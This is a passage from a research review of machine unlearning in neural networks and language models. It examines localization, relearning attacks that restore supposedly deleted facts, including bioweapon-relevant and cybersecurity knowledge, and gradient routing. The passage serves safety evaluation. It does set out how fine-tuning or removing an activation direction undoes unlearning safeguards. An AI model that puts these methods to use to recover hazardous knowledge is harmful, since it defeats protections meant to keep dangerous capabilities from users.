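As a control, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset random channels, matching the number DEL had chosen in each layer. With 16 percent of the weights reset, the random version stayed 8.6 points above the reference model on the forget images, compared with 2.9 points for DEL. The result therefore depended on which channels were reset, not just on how many there were or which layers they were in.

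Resetting whole layers was less selective than DEL. Resetting the layers nearest the input made the network forget well but reduced its general accuracy. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy on new images was 11.7 points below the reference model's, compared with 5.2 points for DEL. Resetting the layers nearest the output preserved general accuracy but made the network forget too little, even though earlier research had described those layers as the ones that memorize.

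DEL's results support the modest claim that resetting weights chosen by their gradients on the forget data can bring a network's outputs close to those of a network that never saw the data. The evaluation measured accuracy and how well the outputs revealed whether an image had been in the training set. It did not measure how quickly the network would relearn the forget images, and results on classifiers may not carry over to facts in language models.

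### Planting the location in advance

In all these experiments the true location was unknown, so a poor result could mean either that the search had failed or that location doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this ambiguity by choosing the location themselves. They made reference models by fine-tuning two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about fictitious authors, leaving out a tenth of the questions as forget data. They then chose a random 10 percent of the value vectors (the rows of each MLP's second weight matrix) and trained each model on the forget data, updating only those vectors, so everything it learned from that data was in a known place.

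They then tested four unlearning methods, letting each change either only the vectors that held the facts or only an equally large random set of vectors elsewhere. The two versions did equally well, with no statistically significant difference for any method on either model. For example, with one method on the 8-billion-parameter model, a score for the balance between forgetting and retention was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one.

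Lee and colleagues conclude that there may be no unique set of parameters that unlearning has to change. That seems right for a model's outputs. But in the random version, the vectors in which the facts had been learned were frozen, so unlearning left them unchanged. It must have suppressed the facts by changing other parameters, and the output scores did not reflect this difference. Lee and colleagues did not try to restore the facts, so the experiment does not show whether the two versions would be equally hard to reverse.

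In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used gradient masks like those of Cloud and colleagues to plant the personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a different 5 percent of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the network. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all of them. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

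Boglioni and colleagues used three groups as forget data, applied existing unlearning methods, and measured whether the changes fell on the designated weights. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen designated weight shows a stronger sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen other weight, so a score of 0.5 means the method targets the designated weights no better than chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods that try to localize knowledge first, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which fine-tunes the model to make the forget answers less likely, scored between 0.51 and 0.52. SimNPO still suppressed the answers well. After SimNPO was applied, the smaller model's output matched only 18 percent of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses.

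For comparison, they also tested a simple method that changed only the weights where the information was actually stored, raising the loss on the forget data and lowering it on the retain data. After this change, the output matched 1.6 percent of the email tokens. They then fine-tuned all the unlearned models to answer questions about other people and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten profile. Models edited at the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but they did no better than models edited with SimNPO on phone and driver's license numbers. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex, although MemFlex's changes were unrelated to where the numbers were stored.

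The tie with SimNPO is hard to interpret because SimNPO lowered the larger model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, whereas the method with the true location changed them by no more than 1.5 points. SimNPO's resistance may therefore reflect general damage rather than erasure, as with the collapsed models in the TRIAGE tests.

The advantage on email addresses is encouraging evidence for targeting designated parameters, but location may not be the only cause. The method that was given the location also used a different training objective from its competitors, and Boglioni and colleagues did not test that objective on an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not try to recover the removed facts. Applying one unlearning method to the designated weights and to a random set, then trying to restore the facts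 in both models, would show whether targeting the designated weights makes removal harder to undo.

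## Deleted facts and images that return when other material is taught

When retraining restores a lost ability, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material afresh. Lo and colleagues retrained their pruned models on the deleted task itself, which can't distinguish between the two. A better design is to retrain on some of the deleted items and test on others that can't be inferred from them. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If a model has lost both dates, and retraining on the first brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

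### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

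Deeb and Roger estimate this with an attack. They divide the forget facts at random into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. In their experiments T had 628 multiple-choice questions and V had 157. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Original training |
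| MMLU | Exam questions, divided into ten groups of subjects that share little information | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates or tests of skill | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Extra fine-tuning before the experiment |

Filtering for WMDP-Deduped left only 785 of 3,260 questions, because questions in T would otherwise have revealed answers to questions in V about the same program or pathogen.

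The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget data while holding down the loss on the retain data. Random incorrect answer trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. The third method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on activations instead of outputs. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write its loss as

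$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \left\| h(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \left\| h(x) - h_0(x) \right\|^2$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is its value in the original model, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for all forget text toward one meaningless vector, so the later layers receive noise instead of a representation of the text. The second term keeps the activations for retain text where they were. Training usually changes only one weight matrix in each of three neighboring layers, so most of the network stays the same.

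Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but did the retraining and testing with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. They set the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value. To score the attack, they compared the unlearned model with the original model after both had gone through the same retraining:

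$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after retraining on T}}$$

For the three datasets from original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options gets 25 percent right. For example, if the original model scored 60 percent and the unlearned model scored 53, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have only 80 percent of the original's score above chance (28 of 35 points). Even so, most of the supposedly deleted facts had survived.

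For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so models treated with those two methods must have answered fewer than 35 percent of the V questions correctly. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so the attack recovered almost nothing from these models.

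In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining on T did recover the information. Most of that recovery disappeared after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to replace the duplicates. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that first teach a model invented facts, as Lee and colleagues did with fictitious authors, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in the original training.

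Only the birthdays dataset had a control model that had never learned the facts. For the other datasets, the conclusion depends on T and V being independent, and retraining on T might also teach general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Such tricks could add a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

### Checking the attack on facts known to be present

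Deeb and Roger also made a model whose facts they knew were hidden rather than removed. They froze the second half of the layers and taught the model random birthdays until it answered 98 percent correctly. They then froze the first half, where training had put the facts, and applied gradient difference to the second half. The retain data were also random birthdays, so the model had to stop giving some people's birth years while still giving others'. Its accuracy fell to 35 percent on the forget birthdays and was 82 percent on the retain birthdays. Retraining on T raised accuracy on V to 83 percent.

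Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25 percent, but retraining still brought back much of what the model knew about the dates of events. This retraining attack also worked on a model hardened with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful knowledge difficult to restore by fine-tuning, though it took a wider search over training settings.

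A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on T works by undoing whatever suppresses both T and V. If unlearning had suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, V might stay hidden while still being in the weights.

### Images that return without any forget data

Image classifiers can regain deleted knowledge even when retraining includes none of the deleted images. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on the retain data alone raised accuracy on those images from around 50 percent to nearly 100 percent.

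Siddiqui and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, and chose 500 airplanes as the forget data. A network will almost always classify a photograph of an ordinary airplane correctly even if it has never seen that photograph, so a correct answer is not evidence of memory. They therefore used the airplanes that are hardest for networks to classify without having trained on them. A network retrained from scratch without these images got just under half of them right.

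Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget images down to about this level. Among them, SCRUB moves the network's outputs on forget images away from the original outputs, Circuit Breakers does the same to its internal representations, and random relabeling gives each forget image a new random label at every step. After ten more passes of fine-tuning on the retain data, networks unlearned with any of these three methods classified nearly all the forget images correctly. The retrained network stayed just under 50 percent after the same fine-tuning, so the retain images could not have taught the classifiers to recognize the atypical airplanes.

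Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 atypical images from all ten classes. They also added up to 100 forget images to the fine-tuning data and tested the networks on the rest. The retrained network's accuracy on the remaining images stayed very low, since learning one unusual image helps little in classifying another, but many of the unlearned networks again came close to 100 percent. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the attack used test images, which the network had never trained on, instead of the retain images. Fine-tuning on familiar training data therefore seems to aid recovery, although the experiments don't show exactly how.

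### How far the weights had moved

Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning had changed the weights. They measured the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after unlearning. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling had moved the weights only a short distance, while methods that resisted the attack better had generally moved them farther.

They also examined networks partway between the original and the unlearned one:

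$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If accuracy collapses somewhere along this line, a barrier separates the two networks, and training that keeps the loss low cannot follow the line back. Siddiqui and colleagues found such a barrier between the original network and the one retrained from scratch, even though both started from the same random weights, but found none between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB.

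They then designed methods to increase the separation. One adds random noise to every weight and fine-tunes on the retain data. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted the attack much better than the earlier methods. A third method, which creates a barrier but moves the weights less, was less effective, so distance predicted resistance better than barriers did.

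The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Scrambling every weight before training on the retain data resembles a shortened version of retraining from scratch, so its success is not surprising. The result doesn't establish that distance itself makes forgetting permanent.

### Why silencing is cheaper than erasing

Most unlearning methods train for a change in the network's outputs or in its activations at one layer, and stop once they achieve it, whether or not the stored information is gone. A hypothetical model shows why gradient descent tends to keep facts from reaching the output before it erases them. Suppose the score for the right answer to question *i* is *g* × *m<sub>i</sub>*, where the weight *m<sub>i</sub>* stores one fact and all 785 facts reach the output through the shared weight *g*. Every weight starts at 1, and unlearning lowers the sum of the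 scores.

The gradient with respect to *g* is the sum of all the *m<sub>i</sub>*, or 785, while the gradient with respect to each *m<sub>i</sub>* is only *g*, or 1. The shared weight therefore falls much faster than the others. If the steps are very small, the quantity

$$g^2 - \sum_i m_i^2$$

stays constant at 1 − 785 = −784. When *g* reaches zero, every score is zero, but the squares of the *m<sub>i</sub>* still add up to 784. Each *m<sub>i</sub>* is then √(784/785), or about 0.9994. The model can no longer answer any of the questions, but the stored facts have hardly changed. Fine-tuning on 628 of them raises *g* again, and the other 157 return as well.

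Silencing the facts in this way moves the weights by about 1, whereas setting every *m<sub>i</sub>* to zero would move them by √785, or about 28. The hypothetical model has no retain data, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why the removal is shallow. This agrees with Deeb and Roger, who often recovered the facts even after unlearning without a retain loss.

Earlier research found that knowledge deleted from a language model can also return without any training, when the model's weights are rounded to fewer bits. Siddiqui and colleagues think this happens because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding erases the change. Rounding did not revive the forgotten images in their much smaller classifiers.

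### Distance without forgetting

Retain data can also revive facts in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used questions about fictitious authors to measure extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must see before it completes the rest word for word. A 1-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU scored 0.105. One pass through the retain data raised this to 0.412. After the same pass, a reference model that had never trained on the forget questions scored 0.063.

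The distance a language model's weights had moved was a poor guide to whether it would resist such attacks. As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of a model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the weights by 404 units, nearly as far as their own unlearning method did (443 units). But the model still answered 56.2 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3 percent before. Fine-tuning could not restore much because the model had forgotten so little. The model would have seemed very secure if judged only by distance, or only by how much accuracy rose under attack.

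Chen and colleagues propose measuring where the changes fall. For the weight *W<sub>ij</sub>*, which carries input *j* to output *i*, they define its importance to the forget data as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}$$

where *x<sub>j</sub><sup>f</sup>* and *x<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>* are the typical sizes of input *j* on forget and retain data, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two sizes gives the importance to the retain data, *R<sub>ij</sub>*. Their score is cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*), where *D* contains the squared change in each weight and the cosine measures how closely two patterns match. The score is high when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter for the forget data and spared those that matter for the retain data.

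Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned models after an attack with both forget and retain data. Their score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in extraction strength, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the six models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score mainly separates methods that prune selected weights from methods that change all the weights slightly, and it ranks the second group only roughly.

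The proposed reason for the score's success also limits what a failed attack can show. In a linear layer, the gradient for *W<sub>ij</sub>* is proportional to input *j*. If the retain data never activate that input, training on them can't change the weight, so any change that unlearning made to it will remain, whether that change erased the fact or only blocked access to it. So if fine-tuning on retain data doesn't bring the knowledge back, that is weak evidence that it was erased.

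### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe something like the shared weight *g* in real activations. They recorded an 8-billion-parameter model's MLP activations on forget data and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components shared the rest.

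Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. A relearning attack then often reversed more than 90 percent of the change there, but much less along the minor ones. In a simplified theory of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that an attack reverses along component *k*:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T)$$

Here σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of attack steps, and *c* is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, an attack that has reversed 90 percent of the change along the first has reversed only about 2 percent along the second.

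Xiao and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to unlearn along the minor components. They removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, then attacked the models with Deeb and Roger's design. The table gives accuracy on cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions |
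|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU on minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, on minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks away from their original directions, and CIR removes dominant components from the gradients before each update. Changing only the loss for RMU hardly helped, although the theory suggests it should. The large gains came from methods that also filtered the gradients. CIR rests on much the same idea as the loss based on minor components, so the results still support the view that shared directions make unlearning easy to reverse, but that loss contributes only part of the improvement.

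The best combination's accuracy after retraining was close to chance, a much better result than the recovery rates Deeb and Roger reported. General damage doesn't explain this resistance, because the model scored 64.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.1 for the original. The result doesn't prove erasure, though, because the knowledge could still be suppressed in a way that is harder to reverse.

### Irrelevant data that restored nothing

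Siddiqui and colleagues restored deleted images by training on retain data alone, but not all retain data has this effect. Dang and colleagues used a close relative of RMU that adds a fixed vector to the activations on forget text instead of replacing them. They used it to unlearn biology and cybersecurity material in models with about 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on between 5 and 1,000 samples of forget texts, texts from a closely related field, or Wikipedia articles. Small numbers of forget or related texts fully restored the knowledge, but the Wikipedia articles did not restore it.

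The knowledge was still present, since other data revived it in the same models. Wikipedia text probably failed to revive it because Dang and colleagues had used such text as retain data. Unlearning had already trained the models to process it as before, so more of it changed them little. In contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues' retain images came from the same ten classes as the forget images and probably used many of the same weights. Whether retain data revive knowledge therefore seems to depend on how much their processing overlaps with that of the forget data.

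Dang and colleagues' results also include an unplanned test on held-out material. Unlearning with a random vector had lowered one model's accuracy on biology questions from 63.9 to 26.8 percent. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1 percent. Those five texts can't teach that much biology, so fine-tuning must have undone a suppression that the two subjects shared.

Another attack, which used no fine-tuning, compared activations in the original and unlearned models to find the average direction in which unlearning had shifted them, then removed that direction. Accuracy on biology questions rose to 62.8 percent. The attack needs a copy of the original model, but an average shift in the activations could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amount to "superficial masking" rather than "true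 erasure".

### Can a little fine-tuning teach the ability?

A serious objection to using fine-tuning as a test of what a model knows is that even a small amount of data might give the model a new ability, or bring out an existing one that no prompt to the unchanged model could. Developers who assume that every ability seen after fine-tuning was already present would then overestimate the danger and might withhold models that are safe to release.

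The objection can be stated in terms of inputs and parameters. Let *f*(*x*, θ) be the model's output for input *x* and parameters θ, and let θ\* be the parameters after training. Testers can try only a limited set of inputs, *E*, and want to rule out a set of bad outputs, *B*. The model may behave well on every input in *E* and still produce a bad output for some input that nobody tried. Fine-tuning tests replace the search for that input with a search through nearby parameters. They can rule out a dangerous input only if the following is true:

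$$\exists x:\ f(x,\theta^*)\in B \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \exists x'\in E,\ \theta':\ f(x',\theta')\in B \ \text{ and } \ d(\theta^*,\theta') \text{ is small}$$

In words, the assumption is that if some input makes the trained model misbehave, then a small change to the parameters makes it misbehave on an input that testers can try. If this assumption holds, and no small change produces bad behavior on such inputs, then no bad input exists. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds in general, or which measure of distance *d* would make it hold. A real attack also covers only some of the possible changes, so it can miss one that produces bad behavior.

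The objection is that the reverse implication doesn't hold. A small change to the parameters can produce the bad output even if no input would have produced it in the unchanged model. In the hypothetical model with 785 facts, no prompt can extract an answer while *g* is exactly zero, but brief fine-tuning restores all the facts. A company that lets customers send prompts but keeps the weights private might reasonably consider this model safe. If it published the weights, anyone could fine-tune the model and recover the facts.

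Testing on held-out facts answers part of the objection. If T gives no information about V, fine-tuning on T can't have taught the model the facts in V, so any it then reproduces must already have been in the weights. This shows that a fact survived deletion, even if no prompt could have revealed it. When the attack trains on the tested facts themselves, a reference model can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one pass on the forget and retain questions together. This raised the RMU-unlearned model's extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.742, but the reference model's only from 0.064 to 0.071. The fine-tuning taught the reference model almost nothing, so nearly all of the unlearned model's gain must have come from information already in its weights.

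Held-out testing doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code can't easily be divided into independent parts, because practice on some problems helps with others. Predicting virology papers is a similar skill, because a model trained on some abstracts learns vocabulary and style that help it predict the rest. Tests of that ability therefore still need a filtered reference model.

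## Deleting a trained-in region: children's stories and virology

Post-hoc unlearning starts from a model that has already stored the knowledge in places nobody chose. Cloud and colleagues instead prepared for the deletion before training. Their method, called expand, route, ablate, adds spare neurons to a language model, uses gradient routing to direct learning from the forget data to those neurons, and deletes them after training. They tested it first on a small model trained on children's stories, then on a larger model whose training data included text about viruses. For the children's stories, they also trained reference models on filtered data.

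### Spare neurons for stories about trees

The small model has 28 million parameters in eight layers and was trained on 400,000 simple stories written by another language model. A fifth of the stories contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals. These stories were the forget data, and the rest were the retain data.

Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to the MLP of each of the first five layers, or 320 in all. They then trained the whole model from scratch, with masks on the forget stories. For each token the model had to predict, the new neurons received the full gradient, while the mask multiplied the gradient of the original neurons in the same five layers by

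$$m = w - 0.75\,(1 - w)$$

The value *w* is 0 for tokens that occur only in forget stories and close to 1 for tokens that are just as common in retain stories. For "tree", *w* is 0 and *m* is −0.75, so the original neurons moved in the direction that made "tree" harder to predict. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, which gives it a *w* of 0.585 and an *m* of about 0.27. For "water", *m* is about 0.99, so all the neurons learned to predict it almost as usual.

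The masks still let the word embeddings, the attention blocks (which pass information between tokens) and the last three layers learn from the forget stories. Cloud and colleagues had also tried using attention heads as the designated region, but deleting them greatly hurt performance on the retain data.

After training, they deleted the 320 neurons and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 64 retain stories until the loss on those stories stopped falling, usually within two steps. As a control, they put another model through the same expansion, deletion and repair but trained it without masks. Deleting the extra neurons hardly affected this model, so removing 320 neurons does not by itself explain what happened after routing.

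### Retraining on 64 forget stories

Cloud and colleagues compared their method with filtering, RMU and DEMix layers. Each layer of the DEMix model had one MLP for retain stories and another for forget stories. After training, they deleted the forget MLPs.

They then ran a relearning attack on every model, fine-tuning it on 64 forget stories and recording the lowest loss it reached on unseen forget stories. From this they subtracted the forget loss from before unlearning:

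$$\text{robust unlearning} = L_{\text{forget}}(\text{after removal and retraining}) - L_{\text{forget}}(\text{before removal})$$

When every forget story was labeled, RMU produced the highest forget loss before the attack, but the attack undid most of the increase. The filtered model resisted the attack best. The model trained with masks ended with a higher forget loss than the RMU model, but this training had already made it worse at predicting forget stories before the deletion. Once the subtraction corrected for that earlier difference, the method only matched RMU. Applying RMU after the deletion worked better than either method alone.

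Matching RMU is a low bar, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts it had hidden. The subtraction also corrects only for damage that existed before the deletion. Deleting the neurons does further general damage, and some of it may remain after the brief repair and be counted as forgetting. Even with that possible advantage, the method fell short of filtering when all the data was labeled. The ablated model could therefore still recover the knowledge more easily than a model that had never read about trees could learn it.

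Samples of the models' writing show how a high forget loss can come from missing knowledge or from general damage to the model. Cloud and colleagues trained versions of the models on 1.6 million stories and gave them an opening sentence about a big oak tree. The filtered model continued fluently but apparently had not learned what an oak tree is, since in one story the oak was a shiny character called Bob who went to the store for thread. The ablated model's continuations were ungrammatical, but one of them had squirrels on a branch, which suggests that some knowledge of trees remained. Given an opening about a girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote mostly coherent stories with a few garbled phrases. These examples are only illustrative, because there were just two samples per opening.

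The negative masks may add to the damage. In the hypothetical network that predicts *a* + *b*, suppose *a* is designated, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at zero. If *a* gets the full gradient and *b* gets −0.75 times the gradient, *b* falls by 0.75 for every 1 that *a* rises, and the prediction reaches 1 when *a* = 4 and *b* = −3. Deleting *a* then leaves a prediction of −3, which is much further from the right answer than the untrained network's 0. The error would be very high because training had pushed *b* the wrong way, and retraining would take longer because *b* would have to move further.

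Cloud and colleagues worried that such an "internal tug of war" might explain their results. In preliminary measurements, their models had a higher loss than the filtered model on the unrouted tokens of forget stories, but a lower loss on the routed tokens. If the original neurons had mainly learned to suppress words like "tree", one would expect the reverse. But the lower loss on routed tokens also weakens the claim that the knowledge is absent. The filtered model had never seen the word "tree", so a model that predicts such words better has presumably kept some knowledge of them.

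### Unlabeled stories and absorption

Nobody can label every dangerous passage in a real training set, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with only some of the forget stories labeled, and treated the rest as retain data. With half the labels missing, the "filtered" model was still trained on about 40,000 stories about trees.

The expand, route, ablate method raised the forget loss more than filtering did whenever fewer than 100 percent of the forget stories were labeled, both before and after retraining on 64 stories. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) reports that, before retraining, the loss rose by about 0.5 with this method and 0.3 with filtering when half the forget stories were labeled, and by about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter were.

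Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, meaning that what the designated neurons learned from labeled stories also helped predict the unlabeled ones, so the other parameters had less to learn.

The two-weight network shows how much this might help. Let a share *p* of the forget examples have labels. Labeled examples change only *a*, this time with a mask of zero on *b*, and unlabeled examples change both weights equally. For every 1 that *a* gains, *b* gains 1 − *p*. Training stops when *a* + *b* = 1, which leaves

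$$b = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

When half the examples are labeled, *b* ends at 1/3, so a third of the answer survives the deletion of *a*. A filtered network would learn the whole answer from the unlabeled half. When only 5 percent of the examples are labeled, *b* ends at 0.49, barely below the 0.5 it would reach without masks. Most of the advantage over filtering would then come from deleting one of two weights that had split the answer between them. A real network has many features that it learns at different times, so these numbers don't predict how one would behave, but they suggest that absorption is a matter of degree.

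Nardo makes the stronger claim that the model is under no pressure to duplicate dangerous information because it can always draw on the designated region. A commenter called this the crux of the argument. In the two-weight network, the pressure on *b* disappears only once *a* has learned the answer. Until then, every unlabeled example trains both weights.

DEMix does not show absorption because it runs only one expert per layer on each text, so the forget experts never help with unlabeled stories. With half the labels, the forget experts trained on about 40,000 stories, while the retain experts trained on about 360,000, including the roughly 40,000 unlabeled ones about trees. At every level of labeling except 100 percent, deleting the forget experts and using the retain experts instead made the model better at predicting forget stories. GRAM, a 2026 method from Anthropic, still builds on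 both DEMix and gradient routing.

The comparison with DEMix supports the idea that the whole network has to run on every example, but the comparison with filtering is less clear. Routing also raised the retain loss, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. If deletion made a model worse at every kind of story by 0.2, its forget loss would rise by 0.2 without any absorption. A fairer test would compare the methods' forget losses at the same retain loss. Some of the harm came from masking the gradients of activations. Shilov and colleagues later found that masking the gradients of parameters instead improved both retain and forget loss.

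Cloud and colleagues cite other experiments as evidence of absorption. In one, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and, whenever the next token was "California", let only one of the numbers that pass between its middle layers carry the gradient. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Changing that number made the model write about California. However, language models generally represent related words in similar ways, so a direction that represents California would probably be close to the one for Oregon even without absorption. The experiment also did not delete anything, so it doesn't show how much knowledge of California was stored elsewhere in the model.

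The other experiment used a simulated agent that moved around a grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. If the researchers could see which goal the agent had reached, they let the update change only the module for that goal, and otherwise they let it change both. Even when only 1 percent of goal squares were labeled, switching off the ghost module gave better results than the alternatives they tested. But the design also included a gate, trained with an extra loss to choose the right module. Without the gate, the modules specialized somewhat at first, but on average this faded as training continued, so routing the labeled examples was not enough by itself to keep the two behaviors apart.

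### Twenty words about viruses

The larger model has 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and about half the papers in the WMDP-bio forget set. Researchers use that set to test the removal of knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens, among them "virus", "RNA", "vaccine", "cell" and "tumor". When the model had to predict one of them, they routed the gradient to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The mask for the other neurons in those layers was −0.00000005, practically zero.

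This labels far less than the story experiment did. In the sentence "The virus enters the cell by its spike protein", the masks apply only while the model learns to predict "virus" and "cell". Learning to predict "spike" or "protein" updates the whole network. If deleting the 640 neurons removed virology in general, most of that knowledge must have ended up in them through absorption.

After the deletion, Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two WMDP-bio papers and recorded the lowest loss on other papers from the same collection. The changes in brackets are relative to the loss before deletion.

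| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same papers, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The deletion alone gives no evidence that the neurons specialized in virology, because it hurt performance on ordinary text more than on the virology papers. The evidence for localization is in the last column, where the loss on virology stayed 0.182 above its starting value. The typical probability of the right token was thus about 17 percent lower than at the start, compared with only about 3 percent lower for ordinary text.

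The gap was nearly as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had not just become less likely to write "virus" or "vaccine". They take this as further evidence of absorption, but the smaller gap comes from the same retraining as the larger one, so its reliability also depends on how fair that retraining was.

### The dispute over unequal retraining

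A reader objected in an online discussion that the retraining was unfair. As the reader described it, the team fine-tuned the model on 32 different examples of ordinary text but tried to restore virology with the same two examples, repeated ten times. A model learns less from two repeated examples than from 32 different ones, so virology might have recovered less even if the deleted neurons had nothing special to do with it. The result therefore could not show that virology was harder to relearn.

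The model saw much more ordinary text than virology. Each of the 32 repair steps used 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the model saw 4,096 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, of ordinary text before it saw two papers on virology.

The team replied that the criticism was valid. Their only aim in training the damaged model on web text had been to make it coherent again, and they had noticed that this also lowered the loss on virology. They then retrained the ablated model 12 times, with different data each time, on the original training mixture, which contains some of the WMDP-bio papers. The loss on ordinary text fell almost to its value before the deletion, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its value before the deletion. They argued that both losses should have recovered at roughly the same rate if the deletion had done only general damage.

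The new test removes the most obvious unfairness, but this last assumption is doubtful. Most of the mixture is ordinary web text, so after general damage the model may recover more slowly on specialized material because it sees less of it. A control model trained without masks could settle the question. The deletion would need to do about as much initial damage to it, which might mean deleting more neurons, since losing the added ones barely affected the control model in the story experiment. If virology lagged by 0.1 in that model too, the gap would not be evidence that routing had an effect.

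The team also said they had updated the paper with the new test. But the latest version as of July 2025 was the second, dated November 29, 2024, which predates the exchange and has only the original test. The figure of 0.1 therefore comes only from a short forum reply.

Taken at face value, a gap of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the right token was still about 10 percent lower than before the deletion. The deletion had raised the loss by 1.687, so about 94 percent of the increase had gone. But much of that increase came from general damage, so the recovery does not mean that 94 percent of any deleted virology knowledge had come back.

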